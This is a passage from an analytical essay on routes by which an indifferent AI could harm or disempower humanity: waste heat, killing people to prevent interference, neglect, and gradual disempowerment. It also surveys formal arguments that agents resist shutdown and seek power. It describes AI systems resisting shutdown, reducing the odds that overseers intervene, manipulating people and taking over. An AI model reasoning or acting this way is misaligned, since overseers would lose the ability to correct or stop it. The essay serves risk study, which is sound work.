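*AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) gives world energy demand as 633 exajoules a year, or about 2.0 × 10¹³ watts. The sunlight that reaches the Earth carries 5,474,000 exajoules a year. The planet reflects 30% of it and absorbs the rest, about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts. Absorbed sunlight is about 6,000 times human energy use, so energy use would need only about 13 doublings to match it.

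After those doublings, the Earth would have to get rid of twice as much heat as it does now. The power that a planet radiates rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature:

P = 4πR²σT⁴,

where R is the planet's radius, σ is a physical constant and T is the temperature in kelvins. To radiate twice the power, T must rise by the fourth root of two, or about 19%. Seen from space, the Earth now radiates like a body at 255 K (−18 °C), and this would rise to about 303 K (30 °C).

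The ground is warmer than that because the atmosphere traps heat. Its average temperature is about 288 K (15 °C). Balbi and Lingam's formula for the warming at ground level can be written as

ΔT / T₀ = (1 + Q/F)^¼ − 1,

where T₀ is the starting temperature, Q is the waste heat per square metre and F is the absorbed sunlight per square metre. When Q equals F, the average ground temperature comes to about 342 K, or 69 °C.

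People would be in serious trouble well before then. The table combines Balbi and Lingam's danger thresholds and formula with Nachtrieb and Smith's energy figures. World energy use has grown by about 2% a year since 1964, and electricity demand from AI has recently grown at a rate of 15%.

| Average warming at ground level | Consequence | Energy use compared with today | Doublings | Years at 2% growth | Years at 15% growth |
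|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 °C | Possible collapse of biodiversity worldwide | 520 times | 9 | 310 | 42 |
| 12 °C | Large areas too hot for humans and other placental mammals | 1,070 times | 10 | 350 | 47 |
| 42 °C | The planet may start losing its water | 4,400 times | 12 | 420 | 56 |
| 54 °C | Waste heat equals absorbed sunlight | 6,050 times | 12.6 | 435 | 58 |

Nachtrieb and Smith calculate that energy use growing at 15% a year would heat the Earth to the boiling point of water in 67 years. They apply that rate to all human energy use from the start, although AI accounted for only 1.5% of electricity in 2024. Starting from AI's actual share would add at least 28 years. Smith works for the rocket company Blue Origin, and the paper recommends collecting solar power in space, but neither fact changes the physics. Fuel would not run out first. They estimate that the oceans hold enough deuterium,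 a form of hydrogen suitable for fusion, to supply today's demand for about 25 billion years.

The example assumes that all the growth happens on the Earth's surface and that the energy doesn't come from sunlight that already reaches it. Solar panels on the ground cause less warming, because they mostly use energy that would have heated the ground anyway. Balbi and Lingam calculate that an ideal black panel adds only about 30% as much heat as a fusion plant of the same power. Covering the whole planet with such panels would still warm it by about 27 °C, according to their formula. It would also leave nowhere to grow food.

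A system could also put its computers in orbit, where they would radiate heat into space without warming people's surroundings. It would have its own reason to do this, since computers are harder to cool in hot surroundings. Companies are already planning data centres in orbit. The table is therefore not a forecast.

To cause this harm, a system would need to run an industry that uses hundreds of times as much energy as the world does today. It would not have to fight anyone if people failed to stop the growth, but at 2% a year they would have three centuries to act. The route is frightening only if growth is much faster. In The Spectator's summary of the fictional Sable story from Yudkowsky and Soares's book, small fusion-powered generators copy themselves every hour until the oceans boil. If energy use doubled every hour, it would reach about 8,000 times today's level in thirteen hours.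 This is consistent with the heat calculation, but nobody has built a generator that can copy itself, and doing so at that speed may be impossible.

Heat is the easiest by-product to calculate, but there are others, such as air pollution. Many pollution rules exist to protect human lungs, which machines don't have. A system that controlled its own factories would have no reason to pay for filters unless the pollution damaged its equipment or people could still force it to.

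### Removing people who might interfere

People might switch a system off, change its goals or build another one. Soares emphasizes the last possibility. People who have just built one superintelligence may soon build a second with different goals. Humans alone might pose no threat to the first machine, but the second could compete with it for everything it hopes to use. The first machine would therefore have a reason to act against people early, even if their land and bodies were worthless to it. Soares expects it would find killing people easier than making all its infrastructure strong enough to withstand whatever they built next.

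Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe a system's reason to avoid being switched off without appealing to fear or hatred. Let V be the value that a system expects from a course of action, judged by its own goal and after counting the costs. It has a reason to keep running when

V(continue) > V(stop).

The inequality does not always hold, because the task may be finished, another system may be ready to take over, or resisting may hinder the system's goal more than it helps. Even when the inequality holds, a trained system may not act on its reason to resist, or may try and fail.

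Soares's argument is weakest where it moves from interference to killing. A system that wanted to prevent a rival could seize the few factories that make advanced chips. Killing billions of people would be a drastic alternative, and it could provoke the resistance the system wanted to avoid. A system that could easily kill everyone might also find it nearly as easy to watch them, so it might not need to kill them. The best reply is that watching people takes resources for as long as they exist, whereas killing them takes resources only once. That difference would matter to a system with no regard for people, though perhaps not very much if surveillance took few resources.

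This route requires the most ability. The system would have to predict how governments and armies would respond, prepare unnoticed or become too strong for detection to matter, and reach people on remote islands and in submarines. Then it would have to survive without human labour. It would also be killing on purpose, so the harm is unwanted only in the sense that the system would value human deaths as a means to something else and not for their own sake.

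### Neglecting people who depend on the system

Suppose a city lets an AI system manage its electricity, water and food deliveries. The system does this well for twenty years, and the engineers who knew how to run the network by hand retire. Then the system diverts the electricity to a use that better serves its own goals, and the water pumps stop, even though it hasn't attacked anyone.

Neglect can also happen through ordinary buying and selling. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes an economy in which AI systems do most of the work and people account for a shrinking share of spending. Businesses then have less reason to maintain the supply chains that keep people alive. Goods that need a lot of land or energy become expensive, and some necessities eventually disappear from the market. Other things, such as entertainment in virtual worlds, might remain plentiful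 because AI thinking would still be cheap.

People fed millions of horses because they needed the horses' work, and the number of horses fell sharply once cars could do that work. Many of the remaining horses are alive because some people enjoy having them around, but an AI system indifferent to human welfare would not have that reason to keep people alive.

Dependence also makes it harder to switch a dangerous system off. A hospital cannot safely shut down the software that runs its ventilators unless it has another way to run them, and that backup has to be independent of whatever has gone wrong. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that backups that are copies of the same system can make matters worse, because they keep the service going but give people more copies to find and stop.

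To cause harm through neglect, a system only has to be good enough at its job for people to give up the alternatives. It needs no secret plan, weapons or superintelligence, so of all the routes, neglect requires the smallest advance on present technology. It could kill many people, but it is less plausible as a cause of extinction, because communities that still grew their own food and pumped their own water could carry on unless something else took their land or ruined their climate.

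### What people have done to other species

Humans have already done great harm to other species, mostly without malice. IPBES, an intergovernmental body that assesses the state of the natural world, reported in *Nature's Dangerous Decline 'Unprecedented'; Species Extinction Rates 'Accelerating'* (2019) that people have significantly altered three-quarters of the land environment. Crops and livestock use more than a third of the world's land surface and nearly three-quarters of its freshwater resources. About one million of an estimated eight million animal and plant species are threatened with extinction.

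IPBES also ranked the direct causes by their effect so far. Changes in land and sea use came first, followed by direct exploitation such as hunting and fishing, then climate change, pollution and invasive species. Farmers who clear a forest usually do it for the soil, not to kill the frogs that live there. This matches the first route, in which a system takes land because it has a use for it. Climate change and pollution are by-products, like the waste heat. Direct exploitation most closely resembles a machine's use of living bodies as raw material.

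The comparison supports only the claim that a species can destroy others on a huge scale while pursuing ordinary aims. It does not show that humans would die out in the same way. People live on every continent and can eat almost anything, so they are harder to wipe out by accident than a frog species found in one valley. They can notice what is happening, organise and fight back. They also design the machines, an advantage that the gorillas in Bostrom's analogy lacked.

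The comparison is too reassuring in other respects. The damage humans do is limited because they need working ecosystems for food and clean water, and because many people care about wild animals for their own sake. IPBES reports that nature is generally declining less rapidly on land managed by Indigenous Peoples and local communities, so the way people treat the land makes a difference even when other pressures are growing. An indifferent system with its own industry might not need crops or breathable air, and it would not care about us.

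The extinctions people have caused also had no single planner. Billions of people wanted food, timber or roads, and the losses added up. We can therefore learn more from these extinctions about many separate actors than about one machine with one goal.

### Harm without a single dominant system

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control of their future even if no AI system ever seized power. They start from the claim that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests fairly well today, but wouldn't necessarily do so under other conditions. People influence these institutions deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and also simply because the institutions need them. A customer can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want to earn money, and the customer has money because someone needs their work too. In the United States, consumers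 account for around 70% of spending in the economy, and workers have received around 60% of national income for more than a century.

Suppose AI systems can do nearly all of this work more cheaply. Firms that insist on human workers and human approval lose business to firms that don't. Wages fall, so people have less to spend, and businesses respond less to what people want. Strikes stop working because employers can manage without the strikers. Where markets already reward something harmful, such as addictive products, AI systems may pursue the reward more effectively than people did.

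The same thing could happen to governments. A state that depends on its citizens for taxes, labour and soldiers has to keep them reasonably content, but it would have less reason to if most of its revenue came from taxing AI companies. The companies could also use their growing profits to influence politicians and public opinion, which would make it easier to replace more people. Kulveit and colleagues think the process would be so hard to stop because it spreads from one area to another.

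Human disempowerment can be relative or absolute. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than they are today but control a shrinking share of the economy, most of which eventually serves purposes unrelated to them. In absolute disempowerment, people cannot meet their basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. This can happen even while the economy grows quickly. Someone whose income doubles while food and housing prices rise tenfold becomes much poorer.

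Every AI system in this scenario could be doing exactly what its owner asked. Kulveit and colleagues therefore say that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent the harm. The economy as a whole would be indifferent to human welfare, because it would keep rewarding growth even after growth no longer depended on people.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) presents a flowchart of a similar sequence, in which capable AI spreads, people lose their jobs, and they can no longer afford what they need to survive. It concludes that much of the protection would have to come late in this sequence, from managing how society adopts AI and making sure that people's needs are met.

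The most natural objection to that conclusion is that governments could tax AI companies and share out the money, and people could own the machines. Retired people in many countries already live well without working. Kulveit and colleagues accept that redistribution might keep people comfortable for a while, but they doubt the payments would last once neither the economy nor the state needed the recipients. Pensioners are in a stronger position because they can vote and because their children, who are fond of them, still do the work.

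Oil-rich countries offer some evidence, because their governments can rely less on taxing what citizens earn. Several are autocracies, which fits the worry. But Norway, which had strong institutions before it found oil, has remained a democracy. Citizens do not automatically lose their influence when their government stops needing their taxes, although no oil state has yet been able to do without people altogether.

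*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios including this one, points out that they all assume AI will keep progressing without interruption while people slowly lose power. That is a lot to assume over several decades, because a financial crash, a war or a public backlash could interrupt the process, and people who still had votes and property could use the time to change the rules. Kulveit and colleagues plausibly explain why such efforts would be difficult, but they have not shown that the efforts would fail.

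### Who intends the deaths?

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) classifies scenarios in which AI leads to the death of all or almost all humans. A scenario is unintentional if nobody intended to kill. Otherwise, it is classified by who did: a state, another institution such as a company, a small group of individuals, or the AI itself. A scenario that fits more than one of these five categories goes into the earliest one that fits. A plan to kill only some people counts as intentional if almost everyone dies as a result.

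Their story of unintentional harm resembles Kulveit and colleagues' absolute disempowerment. It begins in 2026 with language models handling business correspondence. Humanoid robots become common, people befriend them, and some places grant them legal rights. By the 2030s robots are the main producers, consumers and voters. Landowners then find that solar panels for machines pay better than crops, so region after region gives up farming. People protest but are too few and too poor to matter, and most of those left starve or die from other side effects of the machine economy.

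The story clearly explains how land prices could lead to people's deaths. But it depends on governments giving robots the vote and then letting food production collapse, though even harsh governments usually try to keep their capital cities fed. When some humans turn to violence, the machines intentionally kill them "as pests". Critch and Tsimerman still call the scenario unintentional, presumably because most of the deaths come from hunger.

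Their story about an AI that intends to kill also blurs the line between intentional and indifferent harm. By imitating people, a social-media system has picked up a human-like desire to survive. It obtains a stolen copy of a more general AI, and together they take over the internet. After a war, the new rulers keep the surviving humans comfortable until a robot economy no longer needs them. Then they harvest all living things, including people, for materials and fuel. By the end, the machines treat people as an indifferent system would, but the deaths count as intentional because the machines kill people knowingly.

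Harm without malice spans more than one of the five categories. Deaths from lost farmland, waste heat or neglect can be unintentional. A system that kills people to prevent interference, or takes them apart for materials, acts intentionally even if it feels nothing about them. The difference matters because monitoring a system for plans to kill people would not stop a market from pricing them out of food.

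Critch and Tsimerman do not estimate how likely any of their stories are. They also consider only cases in which people are killed, which leaves out extinction through infertility or falling birth rates. A population that lived in comfort but had no power might dwindle in that way.

### Would institutions and physical barriers stop it?

Each route faces considerable obstacles. Courts enforce property rights, regulators close dangerous factories, engineers can disconnect data centres, and people live in too many places for one disaster to reach them all. Sienicki and Sienicki take these obstacles seriously. They do not predict extinction, and they insist that anyone who does must explain both how a disaster would start and why survivors could not adapt. A global disruption might not destroy civilisation, and some people could survive even if civilisation collapsed.

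Several things would have to go wrong for a misaligned system to cause a permanent catastrophe. Its developers would have to give it the wrong goals or constraints. Tests would have to miss the problem, or managers would have to ignore the results. The system would need enough access to affect the outside world, which people might give it because access makes it more useful. Companies and governments would have to allow its use, people would have to fail to stop it once the harm began, and the survivors would have to be unable to recover. These failures need not happen in that order, and some disasters could bypass several of them, but one effective barrier in the right place would be enough to prevent a permanent catastrophe.

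Sienicki and Sienicki point out that to get past these barriers, a system needs not only intelligence but also the freedom to act, resources, authority and often the cooperation of others. A brilliant system that can only answer questions has less direct power than a mediocre one that runs an electrical grid. This is a good objection to arguments that go straight from superhuman intelligence to human extinction, but it is less reassuring if people keep giving capable systems more access because doing so is profitable.

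Counting barriers can also make a system look safer than it is. If six barriers each fail one time in ten, and their failures are unrelated, all six will fail together only one time in a million. But if every barrier relies on the same AI model to spot trouble, and that model has a blind spot that matters one time in a hundred, the chance of total failure is about one in a hundred. Adding a seventh barrier that uses the same model won't help. These numbers are invented, but Sienicki and Sienicki give the same warning about safeguards that share data, infrastructure or mistaken assumptions.

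The barriers protect better against some routes than others. They are strongest against waste heat, because an industry that large would be impossible to miss and, unless machines could multiply extremely fast, people would have many years to object. They are also strong against a system that tries to take farmland by force while it still needs human workers. The usual barriers are less reliable against a system that is trying to remove people, because it would look for ways around them. The main protection in that case may be that humans are numerous and widely scattered.

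Sienicki and Sienicki also consider the reply that institutions will adapt. Aviation, medicine and nuclear power all became safer as people learned from accidents and wrote better rules. This is a reason for optimism, but the rules for AI may not arrive in time. Investigators could study each plane crash and change the next plane, but this method works only if the accidents are small enough for society to survive.

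They separate two ways of reaching a permanent disaster, by which they mean extinction, a collapse without recovery or a lasting loss of human influence. If C is a civilisation-scale catastrophe involving AI and E is a permanent disaster, then

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C),

where Q is the chance of avoiding every kind of permanent disaster once the catastrophe has happened. For example, if the chance of a catastrophe were 10% and Q were 95%, the first term would come to 0.5%. Food stores, independent power supplies and people who can still run things by hand all help to raise Q.

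That emergency planning may not reduce the second term, which includes gradual disempowerment. Gradual disempowerment may involve no single event to respond to, and the institutions that ought to respond are changing too. A regulator that replaces its inspectors with AI saves money every year, but it may eventually have nobody left who can tell whether the AI is doing the job properly. Sienicki and Sienicki recommend keeping human expertise, independent infrastructure and the right to challenge automated decisions while people can still take back the authority they have handed over.

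## Would systems with very different goals all seek power and resources?

Instrumental convergence is the claim that very different final goals make the same means useful. It is the usual explanation for why a system whose goal is to calculate digits of pi might take farmland or resist the people who could switch it off, even though its goal has nothing to do with either. The idea is more than fifteen years old, but until recently its defenders mostly illustrated it with examples. Mathematicians and philosophers have since tried to prove it, with mixed results.

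### Omohundro's drives

In *The Basic AI Drives*, a paper he presented at a conference in 2008, Omohundro (2007) argued that AI systems with harmless goals can still do harm. He thought that even a robot built to play chess would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and gather resources without regard for anyone's safety, unless its designers took special precautions. It would do these things without being programmed to, because it couldn't win games while turned off and would win more with more computing power.

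Omohundro listed six "drives", which he defined as tendencies that "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". A capable goal-seeking system would try to improve itself and to act rationally, which includes making its goals clear and consistent. It would guard those goals against change and avoid counterfeit success, such as editing its record of chess wins instead of winning. It would also protect itself, acquire resources, and use them efficiently.

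Bostrom considered the word "drive" unhelpful because it suggests an urge like hunger. People feel no urge to fill in a tax return, but they do it because trouble with the tax office would get in the way of much else that they want. A machine could acquire electricity for the same kind of reason.

### Bostrom's convergence thesis

In the 2012 paper that introduced the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom generalised Omohundro's list. He argued that some means would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. These means were survival, keeping one's final goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. If he was right, people could predict something about a machine's behaviour while knowing almost nothing about its final goal.

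Bostrom also described exceptions. Survival matters to such an agent only as a means to its goal, so a program that can copy itself may not protect any particular copy. An agent might delete part of its own goal if that part took up a lot of memory and would almost never affect a decision. Greater intelligence is useful only if it leads to better choices. The sea squirt larva, for example, digests part of its own brain after attaching itself permanently to a rock.

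Bostrom was less willing to limit the claim about resources. Even an agent with a modest goal could have reason to keep acquiring them. A machine that cared only about its home planet could use material from elsewhere to defend the planet, or to build computers to plan how best to use it. Each addition might help very little, but with spacecraft that copy themselves, it would also take very little effort. The argument is weaker for an agent with rivals of similar power, because they may already have taken everything within reach. Bostrom admitted that nobody fully understood how such competition would affect his conclusions.

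His thesis claims both that resources are useful for nearly every goal and that agents will tend to seek them. Even if the first claim is true, many agents might not seek resources. Most of the later debate is about whether the second claim follows from the first.

### A choice between two branches

A small calculation shows why a system with an unknown goal might avoid being switched off. Suppose an agent must choose between two branches. The left branch has one end state, in which the agent is permanently off. The right branch has *n* end states, and the agent can reach any one of them. Because we know nothing about the agent's goal, we give each end state a random score, treating all of them alike and allowing no ties.

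The agent wants the end state with the highest score. There are *n* + 1 end states, and each is equally likely to have the top score. The agent goes left only if "off" comes top, which has a probability of 1/(*n* + 1), so

P(right) = *n* / (*n* + 1).

With one end state on the right, the agent goes right half the time. With three, it goes right 75% of the time, and with 99, it does so 99% of the time. "Off" scores higher than any single alternative half the time, but it rarely beats the best of a large group, so an agent with many alternatives usually avoids being off even though it has no fear of it.

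The calculation assumes that going right carries no penalty, that the agent can reach any end state there with certainty, and that random scores fairly represent our ignorance of its goal. The answer also depends on how we divide the world into end states, since splitting one outcome into ten would change *n*.

### What Turner and colleagues proved

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a much more general result. They used Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves from state to state and collects a reward in each one. The discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing moves that earns the highest possible total discounted reward.

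They defined the power of a state *s* as

POWER(*s*) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(*s*) − R(*s*)].

Here R(*s*) is the reward for being in the current state, V*(*s*) is the total reward the agent could earn from that state onward if it always made the best choice, and E is the average over all the reward functions the agent might have. Power in this sense is the ability to do well at whatever goal the agent turns out to have. The factor at the front keeps this measure from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

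At the fork, the definition sensibly assigns more power to positions that leave the agent more options. If rewards are random and spread evenly between 0 and 1, being permanently off has a power of 0.5. A position from which the agent can reach any of three permanent end states has a power of 0.75, and one with nine has 0.9.

To define "most goals", Turner and colleagues took a reward function and considered every way of assigning its rewards to the states. Suppose the rewards are 5, 3 and 1, and the end states are "off", reached by going left, and A and B, reached by going right. There are six ways to assign the rewards. "Off" gets the 5 in two of them, so going right is best in the other four.

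The general theorem compares two actions. Suppose one action's possible futures include a copy of the other's, differing only in the names of the states, and the agent cannot reach either set of futures any other way. Then at least as many shuffles of the rewards favour the action with more futures as favour the other. The proof uses the fact that if a reward function favours "off", swapping the rewards of "off" and A produces one that favours A, so the functions that favour "off" can never be in the majority. Because these models usually represent shutdown as a state with no way out, optimal agents tend to avoid it.

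"At least as many" could mean as few as half. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli strengthened the result for environments with more alternatives. In an example with three permanent states besides shutdown, avoiding shutdown is optimal for at least three-quarters of the shuffles, matching the formula for the fork. They suggested that perhaps only one reward function in a million would make dying immediately the best choice for Pac-Man.

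The 2021 theorem applies to an agent that sees everything relevant, chooses perfectly and moves among a finite number of states. Turner and Tadepalli acknowledged that the real world is not fully observable and that trained agents need not be even roughly optimal. They therefore extended the result to many other ways of making decisions, as long as changing the agent's settings could direct it toward different outcomes. The extended result still relies on counting possible goals and does not describe how any particular agent got its goal.

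The theorems are also more about keeping options open than seizing resources. Turner and colleagues conjectured, but did not prove, that optimal agents that care about the distant future would accumulate resources at the expense of others. In his 2022 thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner made no claims about when large-scale power-seeking by AI could become plausible.

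### What random desires predict

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow (2024) got much weaker results by changing one assumption. He imagined a superintelligence named Sia whose random desires could be about what it does as well as where it ends up. For example, a machine that calculates pi might hate to interrupt its calculations, even to get a faster computer. Under this assumption, random desires are equally likely to favour either action in any single choice between two, even if one of them is seizing a power station.

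Gallow did find three biases. One is toward actions that leave less to chance. An action with many possible results mixes outcomes that Sia likes with outcomes that it dislikes, so it is seldom the best choice available, or the worst. If P(*W*) is the chance that an action leads to outcome *W*, our uncertainty about how much Sia will value the action is proportional to

√(Σ P(*W*)²).

This is 1 for an action with a certain result and ½ for an even gamble among four results. Sia therefore ranks the certain action both first and last more often than the gamble.

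Sia also tends to keep its present desires. Suppose it will soon choose between two prizes, and changing its desires would make it choose the first, whatever it prefers now. Sia can get whichever of two outcomes it prefers if it keeps its desires, but only one outcome is possible if it changes them. This is the fork with *n* = 2, so if we treat all the outcomes alike, Sia keeps its desires two times in three.

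The remaining bias is toward choices that leave more options open later. Suppose a game offers a different prize each day and ends when Sia takes one. Sia will usually pass up the first prize, because it is unlikely to prefer that prize to every later one.

Gallow found no general bias toward survival, greater intelligence, better technology or more resources. Even the bias toward having more choices later can work against survival. Suppose Sia can stop safely or play a round of Russian roulette, and gets the same choice again each time it survives. Playing opens up more possible choices, so random desires tend to favour it, despite a one-in-six chance of death each round. Gallow also warned against confusing "more likely" with "likely". People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are unlikely to say either.

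How damaging this is depends on whether real systems would care about their methods as much as Gallow allows. A system that valued particular movements as highly as results would be bad at most jobs, and developers would probably retrain it. But developers also train systems to avoid certain methods, such as deceiving people. Gallow's Sia may have too many arbitrary preferences about how it acts, but a theoretical model with no such preferences omits one of the main things that could restrain an AI system.

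### When does an agent prefer more power?

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Tarsney (2025) tried to defend what he considered an important truth in the idea that agents with very different goals would seek power. He defined an agent's power by the range of outcomes, and of probabilities for those outcomes, that it can bring about. He then asked what an agent with random goals would choose. He assumed only that any set of scores the agent might give to outcomes is as likely as the same scores shuffled among those outcomes, that no set is impossible, and that the agent is not indifferent to everything.

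Tarsney proved that if one position lets an agent do everything another does and more, a random agent will choose it more than half the time. If the better position would let the agent pursue any goal more effectively, the agent will choose it with probability 1, and will even accept some risk of a bad outcome to reach it. Money, energy and computing power come close to having this effect because they help with so many projects. Survival also fits fairly well, because a surviving agent can always choose to do nothing, which is all a destroyed agent can do.

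Real choices are rarely so simple, because gaining one ability usually means giving up another. Tarsney proved that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any single outcome and leave the other nine equally likely. In another, it can raise the probability of any single outcome to 25% and leave the other nine at about 8% each. An agent that dislikes only one outcome does better by ruling it out, because it then always gets an outcome it likes. An agent that likes only one outcome does better by raising its probability, which gives the agent a 25% chance of success instead of 11%. To predict the choice, we would have to know how many of the outcomes the agent likes.

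The difficulty largely disappears when an agent could gain close to absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. Almost any agent would find that attractive, unless its present prospects were already very good or the attempt required large sacrifices. Tarsney therefore expects convergence to be more useful for predicting the behavior of a system with a good chance of gaining such power than that of one that has to live among strong rivals. He adds that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power "would be more than enough to worry about".

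One agent's power does not always reduce another's. If several friends would each accept any pizza that another suggested, each of them has absolute power over which pizza they order. Conflict begins when agents want different things and refuse to defer to one another. An AI system indifferent to human welfare that wanted the land where people grow food would come into conflict with them, at least if they refused to give it up.

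### Why most people don't rob banks

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) asks what an argument for catastrophe would have to show. It is easy to accept that power would help with a wide range of goals, but harder to show that a wide range of agents would therefore pursue it, and much harder to show that they would pursue it so far that humanity permanently lost control of its future.

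Thorstad points out that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. An agent with many goals may likewise have some that limit how it pursues the others, and misalignment does not automatically remove those limits. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but it would have no obvious reason to overthrow anyone.

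He also doubts that advanced systems will be misaligned badly enough. He told the language model GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked if it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is evidence that the model understands why the plan is terrible, which a crude maximiser might not. But it is easier for a model to describe the right choice in a conversation than to make that choice when the wrong one would bring it an advantage.

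Thorstad's objections to the theorems are stronger. He imagines replacing the off state with Dreamland, a huge network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem of Turner and colleagues implies that most reward functions favour going there. In the fork, with nine end states in the outside world and 91 in Dreamland, a random agent stays outside only 9% of the time.

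If this prediction is good, engineers could remove much of the danger by building a Dreamland. If it is bad, presumably because any sensible agent would see little difference between counting one sheep and counting another, then the number of states is a poor guide to what an agent will do, including whether it will resist shutdown.

Thorstad also objects to the shuffling. Someone who helps an old lady across the street could, in a purely mathematical sense, have had values that favoured robbing her. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of possible acts increases the number of shuffles that favour a crime, but it does not make the helper more dangerous. Upbringing does not shape people's values by choosing at random among all the possible orderings, and training does not shape an AI system's goals that way either.

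These objections show that the theorems alone can't predict how real systems will behave. They are less reassuring about a system that is already indifferent to human welfare, because it lacks the concern for others that keeps Thorstad from robbing a bank. It might have other goals that discourage it from seizing power, such as a strong preference for finishing its work quickly, but these would protect people only by luck. Instrumental convergence helps to explain what an indifferent system might do, but it gives no reason to expect that developers will build one.

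### An incentive that needs no random goals

A mathematician, Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, tries to avoid these problems by not counting goals at all. He considers any goal that requires a system to keep running for some time with the goal unchanged. People can stop or redirect the system during that time. His argument can be written as

expected achievement = *X* − *vL*,

where *X* is what the system expects to achieve if nobody intervenes, *v* is the probability that somebody does and *L* is the average loss if they do. As long as *L* is positive, the system does better by its own standards when *v* is lower. This is true of paperclips, digits of pi and chess alike, without any assumption about how common each goal is.

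For example, suppose a machine can expect to make 1,000 paperclips if people leave it alone, but there is a 5% chance that they will intervene and reduce its output by 800. Its expected output is then 960 paperclips. Lowering the chance of intervention to 1% would raise that by 32. If the machine could only do this by winning over its overseers, and that took work that would otherwise produce 40 paperclips, it would do better to accept the risk.

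Clark accepts that Gallow found no bias toward survival, but replies that the goal itself gives a system reason to survive, because a system that stops before finishing a long task will achieve less. This seems right, but only because the argument leaves out systems whose goal is to be shut off, systems whose task is over almost at once, and systems that can pass their work to something else. Clark also excludes goals that require people to exist and do well. A system with such a goal could not gain by wiping people out, though it might still gain by manipulating the few people who control its off switch.

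The argument also assumes that the system sees no benefit in correction. If it expects its overseers to catch its mistakes, or is unsure what its goal should be, an intervention may help it. Then *L* can be negative, and the system has a reason to keep the off switch working. Russell proposed machines that learn human preferences as a way to build such systems.

Even where the incentive exists, Clark concedes that "direction without magnitude yields an incentive, not a prediction". The threat from people might be tiny compared with hardware failures and power cuts, which also threaten every long project. If a system behaves well, its overseers have little reason to intervene, so *v* is already close to zero and lowering it further would not be worth much effort or risk. Where an attempt would be worthwhile, violence is only one option, and it has serious drawbacks while people still supply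 the electricity. The system could also comply, make itself too useful to switch off, or influence the people who decide.

Clark tested whether current AI models could work out the incentive by giving eight of them the premises in neutral language and asking what followed. Six reached the full conclusion in most of their answers, including that the system would have a reason to make intervention less likely or less damaging. The argument is evidently not hard to find, but the test did not measure whether any model would act on it.

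Clark's version is the most secure of these arguments because its claim is the weakest. To turn it into a forecast, researchers would have to find out how many real systems have fixed, long-term goals and treat correction as a pure loss. This again raises the question of which goals AI systems will have, but researchers can investigate it by studying how systems are trained instead of reasoning about all possible minds.

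### What makes the tendency stronger or weaker?

A system has the most reason to keep acquiring resources when its goal can never be finished, such as calculating more digits of pi. Gallow contrasts this with Sia, a hypothetical AI whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, and for which hoarding resources would waste time.

A system with a limited goal may still put unlimited effort into achieving it. Bostrom imagined an agent that has to make exactly 32 paperclips. It could then recount them in case it had made a mistake, and build better equipment to check the count. If each check makes an undetected mistake a hundred times less likely, three checks bring the risk down to one in a million or less. A fourth check would gain almost nothing, but an agent with no other goal would still do it. Even a slight preference for saving electricity would stop it. Limited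 goals are therefore much safer when the system also weighs the resources it uses against the benefit, or stops once a result is good enough.

Agents that care about the distant future have more reason to seek power, because gaining it usually requires sacrifices now and brings benefits later. If an agent values each year at 90% of the year before, a benefit twenty years away counts for 12% of its full value. At 99% a year, it counts for 82%. But an impatient agent may still plan to continue an expansion that is already under way because, as Bostrom pointed out, discounting shrinks the future drawbacks of expanding along with the future gains.

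The chance of success matters too, along with the price of failure. Suppose an agent can accept one safe outcome or try for a position that would let it choose among *n* others. Give every outcome an independent random score between 0 and 1, with all scores equally likely. The attempt works with probability *q*, and failure scores 0. The agent makes the attempt if *q* times the best of the *n* scores is higher than the safe score. On average, the best of *n* such scores is *n*/(*n* + 1), so

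P(attempt) = *q* × *n* / (*n* + 1).

With nine outcomes to choose from, a random agent makes the attempt about 86% of the time if the chance of success is 95%, but only 9% of the time if it is 10%. If failure simply leaves the agent with the safe outcome, it makes the attempt 90% of the time, however small the chance of success, because a low chance of success deters an agent only if it expects to lose something by trying.

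Developers have commercial reasons to weaken several of these restraints. Customers want systems that can take on open-ended projects, work for months without help and succeed at difficult tasks. Competing values, such as a concern for people or a dislike of taking what belongs to others, could still hold a system back when it had plenty of time and was almost sure to win. But those values would have to outweigh what the system stood to gain, and developers could not count on it acquiring them by accident. Tarsney observes that if we know nothing about a system's basic preferences, we have no more reason to expect an aversion to seeking power than an attraction to it.

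## Why might a good outcome be harder to secure than a bad one?

A powerful AI system could do great harm while pursuing almost any goal, but only a small share of possible goals would lead it to treat people well. On this basis, Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, contrasted building friendly AI with "the easier problem of wiping out the human species".

### The easier problem

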